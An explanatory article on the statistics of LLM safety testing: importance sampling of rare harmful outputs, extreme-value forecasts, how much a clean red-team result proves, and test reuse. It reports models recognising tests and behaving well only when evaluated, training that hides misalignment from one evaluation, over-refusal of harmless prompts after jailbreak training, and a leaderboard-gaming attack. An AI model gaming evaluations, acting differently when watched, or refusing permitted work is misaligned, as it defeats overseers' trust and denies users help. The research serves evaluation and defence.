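The 136 families are also a small sample. The published confidence intervals are calculated by resampling whole families, because the four versions of a question are not independent. For a model that passes 86% of families, the margin is roughly 6 points either way. People make mistakes on these questions too. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but their average on a single attempt was 90.8%, below the best models.

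A safety version would replace each question with a harmful request, reword it three times, and count that family of requests as failed if the model complied even once in 16 attempts. This would be a sensible test of a model whose users can regenerate responses, but the results would describe only the requests in the set.

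## Can results on hard items be turned into an estimate of how often failures happen?

They can, but only if the evaluator knows each prompt's chance of entering the test set and every kind of prompt had some chance. Pollsters rely on the same conditions. A pollster can interview ten times as many farmers as a random sample would include and still estimate how the country will vote, by counting each farmer's answer as a tenth of a response. But weighting can't recover the views of people the pollster would never have called.

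### Weighting by the chance of selection

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 prompts from real traffic but can test only 400. An automatic screen flags 200 of the 10,000 as risky. The evaluator tests all 200, and the model fails 60. The evaluator also tests 200 drawn at random from the other 9,800, and the model fails one.

The estimated failure rate for the whole pool is 1.09%, compared with 30% on the flagged prompts and about 15% on all the prompts tested. Every flagged prompt was certain to be tested, so each of the 60 failures among them counts once. Each unflagged prompt had a 1 in 49 chance of being tested (200 out of 9,800), so the single failure among them counts as 49. Adding these gives an estimated 109 failures in 10,000 prompts.

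In general, if πᵢ is the chance that prompt i had of selection, yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and N is the size of the pool, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the prompts tested. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is right on average however good or bad the screen is. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves this for pools split into groups, as here, provided the evaluator tests at least one randomly chosen item from every group. A variant called the Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of language models for code, uses it because it is more stable when the chances of selection are very unequal. In our example the weights add up to exactly 10,000,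 so the two agree.

The 1.09% estimate is imprecise, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged prompts. One failure in 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.75%, at 95% confidence. Among the 9,800 unflagged prompts, that means between one failure and about 270. Adding the 60 known failures gives a range of 0.6% to 3.3% for the whole pool. The flagged prompts add no sampling error, because the evaluator tested them all. Another run might have produced a few more or fewer than 60 failures because the model's outputs vary randomly, but that adds only about 0.13 percentage points of uncertainty either way.

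The standard plus-or-minus formula works badly here. It gives a range of 0.14% to 2.04%, but the failure rate can't be as low as 0.14% because the evaluator has already seen failures on 0.6% of the pool.

The estimate depends heavily on a single result among the unflagged prompts. With two failures there instead of one, it would be 1.58%, and with none it would be 0.60% (the next section covers what a run without failures can show). If the judge was wrong to count the one failure, the estimate falls by nearly half, so an evaluator who has time to check only one verdict by hand should check that one.

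The screen made the estimate only slightly more precise. The standard error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with about 0.51 if the evaluator had tested 400 prompts at random. But with the screen, the evaluator found 60 failures to study, when a random sample would have contained about four.

To get the most precise estimate from 400 tests, the evaluator should give each group a share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results, a rule known as Neyman allocation. Here that means about 47 flagged prompts and 353 unflagged ones, which lowers the standard error to 0.38 points. But the evaluator would then see only about 14 of the 60 flagged failures, so an evaluator who wants to find faults to fix should divide the 400 tests differently from one who wants a failure rate.

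If the evaluator had excluded all unflagged prompts from testing, giving them zero chance of selection, the failure rate for the pool could be anything from 0.6% to 98.6%. Most selected sets have this problem because their builders discarded the easy items and published results only for the rest.

### Why an open-ended search has no weights

A red teamer or an attacking program makes up a prompt, looks at the response, and uses it to decide what to try next. Nobody can work out the chance that a particular prompt had of coming up, and for most prompts it was practically zero. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, write that this kind of search "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation". It shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely anyone is to send such prompts. At best, an evaluator who knows what share of real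 traffic each failing prompt makes up can add those shares to get a minimum failure rate.

An evaluator might be able to do without weights by learning the conversion from earlier models. If their scores on a selected set tracked their failure rates in real use, the same relationship could convert a new model's score into an estimated failure rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For each category of harm, they fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, between earlier models' results on prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour and the rates later measured in ChatGPT traffic. They used these lines to predict the rates for GPT-5.4, and compared this approach with the simulation method described earlier, in which a new model writes the next reply in a random sample of past conversations.

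The random sample gave better forecasts than the selected prompts in six of nine categories. The difference was larger for predicting only whether a failure rate would rise or fall. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the selected prompts, which is barely better than chance.

For GPT-5.4, forecasts from the random sample were no more accurate overall than assuming that every behaviour's rate would stay the same as under the previous model. One behaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

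Random sampling is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. One suggestion is to deliberately over-sample risky conversations and then correct the estimate for the over-sampling, as in the example with the screen.

A search can keep its probabilities if its designers plan for that from the start. Eshra and colleagues begin with a mix of prompts from which a program can draw at random, and then narrow it in stages. They wanted the chance that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would produce a runaway response of 20,000 tokens (word fragments) or more. In the first random batch, a tenth of the prompts got responses of at least 878 tokens. The program generated more prompts of that kind, and a tenth of those reached 1,719 tokens. A tenth of the next batch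 reached 8,118, and about a third of the last batch reached 20,000. The probability is the product of the stages:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.03%

This took 3,700 responses. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced about one runaway response, too few to estimate anything.

The 0.03% applies only to that mix of prompts. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens picked using a small language model's internal map of its vocabulary, so it doesn't resemble what people type. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to define the mix, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of a runaway response fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. They therefore offer the figures for comparing models under fixed conditions, not as forecasts of real use. They checked the method against plain random sampling in only four cases, none of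 which involved extremely rare failures.

### Rare responses to a single prompt

Failures can also be rare because a model's answers to the same request vary. The model might refuse a request 9,999 times and comply the next time. Estimating such a small probability by repeating the request is slow, but importance sampling can speed it up.

A less safe version of the model supplies the responses. The evaluator then weights each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the less safe version:

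failure probability ≈ (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of responses, h(x) is 1 if the judge finds response x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model writes x, and q(x) is the probability that the less safe version writes x. As in the pollster's correction, responses that come up too often in the sample count for less.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the less safe version once in ten. Five hundred responses from the less safe version contain about 50 harmful ones. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

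The second condition from the start of this section also applies here. The less safe version must be able to write every harmful response that the original model might write, and in practice it must be reasonably likely to do so. Suppose the original model has a second way of failing, also with probability 1 in 10,000, which the less safe version produces only once in a million attempts. A sample of 500 responses will almost certainly not include this failure, and the estimate will be half the true value. In the rare sample that does include it, that one response has a weight of 100 and pushes the estimate above 20%, a thousand times the true value. Because of these rare samples, the estimates are right on average even though nearly every one is too low.

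For this reason, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does not rely on importance sampling alone. Its main method measures how often an amplified model fails and extrapolates back to the original, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly between the two. An importance-sampling estimate from the same responses serves as a cross-check because it depends on different assumptions.

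### What 10,000 responses per request revealed

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test on harmful requests. Five small open-weight models received 313 such requests, with no jailbreak or other attack added. Each model answered every request once with its randomness turned off, then 10,000 times with ordinary randomness. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

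| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models depends on the number of answers per request. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers it failed on more.

These results don't mean that the models are unsafe 74% or 64% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports both the share of responses that were unsafe and the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response, for 5,694 prompts sent to Qwen 2.5 7B. When the number of responses per prompt rose from 5 to 150, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response roughly doubled,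 from 771 to 1,554. Someone who wants the average failure rate gains little by repeating prompts and should test more prompts instead.

With 10,000 chances per request, even very rare false alarms by the judge add up, and some of the gap between Olmo and Llama could come from the judge's errors. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that these errors carry over into their estimates.

Importance sampling matched the results of the 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needed only about 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison can't confirm estimates for much rarer failures, because a request with a one-in-a-million failure probability would usually show no failures in 10,000 answers, and the team left out requests with no observed failures.

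The estimates were also very sensitive to wording. The team had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. Many failure probabilities shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful paraphrase.

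The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high (the winner's curse), but the team also checked the worst paraphrases with fresh samples. For 100 of the requests, they collected 100 ordinary responses to each version. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst paraphrases, so the large shifts in failure probability are real, even if the very small starting values are uncertain. A precise failure probability for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for other wordings of the same request, so an evaluator who wants a rate for real use still has to sample the wordings that people use.

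This method requires access to a model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't apply it to a model like Claude or GPT. Angell and colleagues also tested only single-turn conversations with models that don't reason before answering.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, by Yang, Mittal and colleagues (September 2026), applied importance sampling to much rarer events. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10% by ordinary sampling would take roughly 100 billion responses, and checking a faster method against ordinary sampling would take just as many. The team therefore chose events whose true probability can be calculated in another way. Most were as simple as whether a particular word appears in the next 10 to 50 tokens.

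On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, the method needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million samples. Even including the computation needed to prepare the modified model that supplies the samples, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient.

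The gains were smaller for more complicated events. When three words all had to appear, in any order, the method reduced total computation at most about elevenfold, and for the more common of these events it needed more computation than ordinary sampling. Gains were also generally smaller on Gemma-2, a model about 20 times the size of GPT-2 Small. Dangerous behaviour is presumably more like the complicated events, since a model can give harmful help in many ways. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator can't use the observed weights to prove that the samples cover every way the event can happen. The one-in-a-billion results show that the statistics work on small models and harmless words, but nobody has yet verified an estimate that rare for a harmful response.

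### Forecasting the worst query in a large deployment

The methods so far estimate how often failures happen under conditions that the evaluator can sample. A developer may also want to know about prompts that no test has included. For example, if the worst of 1,000 random queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, how high will that chance be for the worst of 100,000?

Engineers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central result is that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values tends to follow one of three families of distributions. If the evaluator can tell which family applies, they can use the highest values in a small sample to learn about the highest values in a much larger one.

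Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to language models. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. Assuming that a suitably transformed failure probability belongs to the Gumbel family, they get a straight line for large n:

−ln(−ln Q(n)) ≈ c · ln n + d

They estimate the failure probability of every query in a random test set, fit a line with parameters c and d to the ten highest, and extend the line.

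A simplified version uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the worst of 1,000 random queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth worst has one of 10⁻⁶. These mark the top 1 in 1,000 and the top 1 in 100. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore shrinks the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. On the straight line, every further tenfold increase in queries also shrinks it by a third.

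| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

In this example, the developer would learn that a deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include one that gets a harmful response about once in 60 attempts, a far higher rate than that of any query in the test.

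Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the team used small random subsets to forecast the worst query in much larger ones. In most experiments, a "failure" meant producing one specific sentence, because the probability of a given sentence can be calculated without sampling responses. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all combinations of test size and deployment size.

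The Gumbel method's average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the danger is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

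In a smaller experiment, the team also sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the worst query's failure probability would exceed 50%.

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. This was true in the experiments, where one set of instructions produced all the queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ, and they note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their largest deployments were also about a thousand times the size of the tests, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

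Angell and colleagues made a related forecast, using 30% of their paraphrases to predict the worst failure probability among the other 70%. The forecast was accurate, but the split was random and each request had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every request must have had paraphrases in both groups. The "unseen" queries were therefore mostly new wordings of requests already used to make the forecast.

### Why the forecast fails on a selected set

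Drawing the straight line requires knowing how rare each of the worst queries is. The worst query in a random sample of 1,000 is roughly in the top 1 in 1,000 of all queries, but the worst query in a selected set of 1,000 could have almost any level of rarity.

Suppose the evaluator in the last example starts with 100,000 queries and keeps the worst 1%. The worst query in this set of 1,000 is also the worst of the 100,000. Its failure probability is 1.7%, and the tenth worst query's is 0.2%. If the evaluator treats the set as a random sample and extends the line, they will forecast that the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 has a failure probability of about 16%. The true figure is 1.7%, because the evaluator has already seen the worst query in a pool of that size.

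This error is easy to correct if the evaluator knows that the set is exactly the worst 1%, because they can then give each query its proper rank. Evaluators rarely know this about real selected sets. If the set was built from another model's failures, both the slope and the position of the line can be wrong.

The forecast can also be too low. An automated search might end with ten rewordings of one successful attack, all with nearly the same failure probability. A line fitted to them is nearly flat, so the forecast for the worst query in a billion is about the same as for the worst in a thousand. To make this kind of forecast, or to estimate the tail average over real traffic, an evaluator needs a random sample of queries, or at least a sample in which each query's chance of selection is known.

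## What does passing a hard test set show, and for how long?

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses every one of them, that clean result doesn't mean its failure rate is zero.

A model with failure rate p passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could plausibly be, the evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

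upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. Statisticians often approximate it as 3/n, which they call the rule of three.

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 0.57% of such prompts. But a model that fails 0.1% of prompts would pass all 520 59% of the time, and a model that fails 0.01% would do so 95% of the time. Reducing the first model's chance of passing to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

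The bound assumes independent prompts, but real test sets contain families of similar prompts. If the 520 prompts came in 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the bound would rise to about 0.8%.

A clean result also applies only to the population that the prompts represent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. Without some link between test prompts and real ones, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

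### How far a clean result should change our minds

A confidence bound treats every clean result on 520 prompts alike, whether the prompts were easy or hard. Kaur argues that a pass is worth only as much as the gap between how often an unsafe model and an acceptable one would fail. Let q₁ be the chance that an unsafe model fails an item, and q₀ the chance that an acceptable model fails it. After n independent passes, the likelihood ratio is

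[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The evaluator multiplies the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 reduces them to a tenth.

Suppose an unsafe model fails 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one fails 0.05%. The unsafe model is then 0.77 times as likely as the acceptable one to pass 520 prompts without a failure. An evaluator who initially saw a 50% chance that the model was unsafe would lower it to about 44% after such a result. If the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance falls to about 7%.

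The table shows how quickly the task grows as failures become rarer. In each row, the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| Unsafe model's failure rate | Its chance of passing 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 46,049 | 92,097 |
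| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The evaluator needs a larger cut in the odds that the model is unsafe when a mistaken release would be worse. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the hundredfold cut. The failure rate assumed for the acceptable model matters less, because setting it to zero would only reduce the number of prompts needed by about half.

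Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in belief that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if an unsafe model would fail on less than about 0.0014% of prompts. For harms that rare, she thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

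She also argues against people who think benchmarks are close to worthless. She calculates that if an unsafe model fails 1% of prompts and an acceptable one fails 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure would. But a single failure would also favour the acceptable model, because an unsafe model would fail about five of those prompts and an acceptable one two or three. With 520 prompts, one failure counts against the model only if the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%.

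### Twenty hard items or twenty random ones

The formula shows why hard items can be so valuable. Suppose an unsafe model fails each of 20 independent hard items 50% of the time, and an acceptable model fails each 5% of the time. If a model passes all 20, the likelihood ratio is about 3 in a million. Passing 20 random items, with failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, gives a ratio of about 0.9.

An acceptable model would pass all 20 hard items only 36% of the time, so evaluators shouldn't insist on a perfect score. Exactly one failure in 20 is still about 20,000 times more likely from an acceptable model than from an unsafe one. The evidence favours "unsafe" only at five or more failures.

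But the result depends heavily on the 50% failure rate. If an unsafe model would fail only 10% of the items, 20 passes give a ratio of about a third. The failure rate is also easy to overestimate. The model that helped to select the items failed all of them during selection, but it fails fewer on a retest, and the model now under test may share only some of its weaknesses. An evaluator who takes q₁ from the selection run will greatly overestimate how much a pass proves.

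Even the strong result excludes only the kinds of unsafety that the items probe, however many items the set has. Suppose nine in ten unsafe models would fail half of the hard items. The tenth has a different weakness, such as obeying instructions hidden in documents, and fails these items no more often than an acceptable model does. A clean result then almost rules out the first nine but is no evidence against the tenth. The likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.1, whether the set has 20 items or 20,000, so an evaluator who starts from even odds is left with at least a 9% chance that the model is unsafe.

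Unlike hard items, random items from real traffic could in principle catch any kind of failure that users meet, but passing twenty of them rules out very little. A developer who wants evidence that is both broad and strong needs several sets of hard items, each aimed at a different weakness, along with a random sample.

### Searches that find nothing

The same reasoning applies when a red team or an attacking program searches for failures and finds none. In this case, q₁ is the chance that the search would have found a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ is the chance that it would have found one in an acceptable model. Kaur chose the rates in this table to illustrate the argument, except in the last row, which extends her example to five campaigns.

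| What found no failure | q₁ | q₀ | Factor by which the odds of "unsafe" fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 benchmark prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 |
| One search campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Five search campaigns | 90% | 10% | 59,000 |
| Five search campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 |
| Five search campaigns | 90% | 90% | 1 |

One campaign that separates safe from unsafe models provides about as much evidence as 4,400 of the benchmark prompts, and more than five campaigns of a kind that breaks nearly every model. The last four rows have the same success rate against unsafe models, so the attack success rate alone doesn't show how much a failed attack means. If an attack that normally breaks 90% of all models fails on the model being tested, the evaluator should also check whether the attack was working.

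A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. When an expert tries 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, the prompts are not independent tests, because one wrong idea at the start can spoil them all. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no access to the first attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her formula in their own favour by counting prompts instead of campaigns. Even separate campaigns may not be fully independent. If five teams all rely on role-play, they will all fail against a model that resists it.

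An evaluator can't estimate q₁ from a search that finds no failures, because the search may be weak or the model may be safe. The evaluator has to run the same search on a reference model known to have the flaw, much as a laboratory checks a medical test on a sample known to contain the disease. Kaur says that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

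A few reference runs give only a rough estimate of how often a campaign breaks the reference model. If ten campaigns out of ten succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, with q₀ at 10%, one clean campaign would cut the odds by a factor of 3.5, much less than the perfect record suggests. The choice of reference model matters too. A model that a developer has trained to obey every harmful request is easy to catch, so a search that always catches it might still miss a model with one narrow weakness.

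Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. An evaluator who can't measure q₀ can assume a high value, which makes the clean result weaker evidence.

Models that recognise tests weaken the evidence further. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. If one unsafe model in ten would recognise the test and behave well throughout, a clean result can't cut the odds that a model is unsafe by more than a factor of ten. Testing a reference model that doesn't recognise tests wouldn't reveal this problem.

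The same report cautions that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't show that the risks are low, because flaws often escape detection, especially when the team has limited access or resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes a little further, stating that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It cites a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in production. Kaur's argument is compatible with both warnings. A search by a team with little time and access has a low q₁, so its failure to find anything is weak evidence. A well-tested search that finds nothing is stronger evidence, but only about the flaws it can find.

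### What happens when developers reuse a test

A pass also loses value over time, even if the model never changes, because attackers invent methods that the test didn't include. When the developer releases a new version, the old result no longer describes the product, and the new version may have benefited from what the developer learned from the test.

Suppose developers work on the 20 hard items until an unsafe model has a 6% chance of failing each one and an acceptable model has a 5% chance. The likelihood ratio for passing all 20 is then 0.8 instead of 3 in a million, so the same perfect score is now only weak evidence that a model is acceptable.

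This can happen even if developers never see the items. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when analysts repeatedly use the same holdout set, the data reserved for testing. The first score is trustworthy because the analyst built the model without using the holdout. If the analyst changes the model in response to that score, the next model depends partly on the holdout's peculiarities. After many rounds, the model may fit the holdout well and new data badly.

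The size of the problem depends on how much information the scores reveal. Ten pass-or-fail answers can produce at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences of results. If the model chosen after any one fixed sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a misleading score, the chance that at least one of these models gets one is at most about one in a thousand. Detailed scores allow far more sequences, so the guarantee is weaker.

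Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to limit how much information about the holdout set leaks to analysts. An analyst computes a score on their own data and submits it for checking. If the holdout score is close, the analyst learns only that the two agree; otherwise, they get the holdout score with random noise added. Analysts can check a huge number of scores this way, as long as they don't overfit too often.

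Blum and Hardt (2015) applied a similar idea to public competitions in *The Ladder*. Their leaderboard shows a new score only when an entry clearly beats the same team's previous best. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team learns little from small fluctuations.

A simple attack can inflate a score on an ordinary leaderboard. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random submissions, the combined entry should score about 57% on the leaderboard. It would score 50% on new questions, because the attacker knows nothing about the subject.

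On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from such an attack grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of items. The Ladder keeps the error to the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

which grows very slowly with k. The guarantee is weak for small sets, though. With 500 items and 100 submissions, the expression comes to about 0.28, or 28 percentage points, before any constant factor.

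Reuse often does less damage in practice than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real photo-rating competition and found little overfitting. They suggest that people who use the test only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule. The ImageNet replication, in which models kept almost the same ranking after a decade of reuse, fits this explanation.

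Safety tests may fare worse. Thresholdout hides the whole holdout set. The Ladder shows competitors the questions and hides only the correct answers, but in a safety test the correct response to a harmful prompt is usually obvious. Developers who can read the prompts can therefore train on them, and neither method protects against that.

### Training on the hardest prompts

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two small Llama models, each on prompts that were hard for it. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, sampled 64 responses to each, and had a panel of three automatic judges label the responses. They kept the prompts that each model failed sometimes but not always, 2,388 for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller one. They then trained each model on the harder half of its own prompts,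 paired with safe responses that it had already given.

The table shows results on separate test prompts. "Mixed" means the team alternated the hard prompts with harmless ones written to look like jailbreaks.

| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
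| 8B, hard prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 3B, before | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B, hard prompts | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3B, mixed | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

The models trained only on hard prompts refused 80–94% of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, across two sets of such prompts. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these models had learned to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. Testing them only on harmful jailbreaks would produce a near-perfect score and would not reveal that they also refuse harmless prompts.

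Choosing the hardest prompts made little difference when the team trained on harmful prompts alone. In mixed training, models trained on the hardest half were safer than models trained on a random half. The attack success rate was 5.1% compared with 7.9% for the larger model, and 3.4% compared with 6.8% for the smaller one. The models trained on the hardest half also refused more of the harmless lookalikes.

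The models got better at resisting jailbreaks they hadn't seen, so they hadn't just memorised the training prompts. But all the test jailbreaks came from existing collections, and nobody developed new attacks against the retrained models.

Anthropic described a more worrying case in May 2026. It trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in its agentic misalignment evaluation, which tests whether AI agents take harmful actions such as blackmail. The model then misbehaved less often on that evaluation, but it did no better on a separate set of automated audits that the training hadn't imitated. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. In Kaur's terms, the training lowered q₁ on that evaluation but left the unsafe model about as unsafe as before.

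Other training in the same work, including training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, did carry over to new situations. So a good score after training can reflect a real change in behaviour, but the original test can't show whether it does.

There is still a case for training on adversarial test items, because their purpose is to help developers fix the failures they reveal. A developer who knows that a prompt extracts weapon instructions, but leaves the fault in place to keep the test valid, puts the public at risk. Training on the items can also improve a model's behavior on other inputs. In the Dynabench project on hate speech, retraining on adversarial posts improved results on an outside test.

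This argument is right about the model and doesn't conflict with the statistics. After a repair, the developer can still use the old items to check that the fault hasn't come back, just as software engineers rerun the test for an old bug. But those items are no longer a fair sample of what the model would do on similar prompts, so the developer needs other items to estimate that.

### Comparing old prompts with new ones

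If models have adapted to public tests, they should do worse on unpublished prompts. Young (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* on ten guardrails, models that screen prompts for harmful requests. The test had 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest gap in the published comparison was 6.5 percentage points, for a guardrail that scored just 56.2% on the public prompts.

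Part of this gap comes from the mix of prompts. Around 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets almost everything through would score much better on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B's overall score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but judging by its published accuracy on harmless and harmful prompts, it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and about 19% of the harmful new ones. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard caught far fewer of the harmful new prompts, about 30% compared with about 91% of the public ones.

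The cause of that fall is unclear. Young wrote the new prompts for the study and framed them as business or research questions, which makes them harder to recognise. Some labels are also open to dispute. One published example of a prompt that a guardrail should block asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many reviewers would call that harmless. Young acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of training on public prompts from the effect of differences in the prompts themselves.

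Naphade (2026) found a milder effect in a larger comparison of chat models, *AIR-BENCH Live*. Language models rewrote the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark, and the same judge scored 14 models on both versions. On a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal), scores averaged 0.06 lower on the new prompts. DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 0.20 and Kimi K2 by 0.19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher. Two models scored 1.00 on both versions because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The rewriting also changed the style of the prompts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training either.

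A developer could test whether a repair carries over to similar prompts by holding back some of the hard items from training. Suppose a search produces 400 hard items, and the developer sets aside a random 200 before training on the rest. The current model, run again on both halves, fails about 42% of each. If the next version fails 5% of the items used in training and 8% of those held back, the repair has carried over. If it fails 5% and 38%, the developer has mostly fixed individual prompts. Because the split was random, differences in difficulty can't explain a gap that large.

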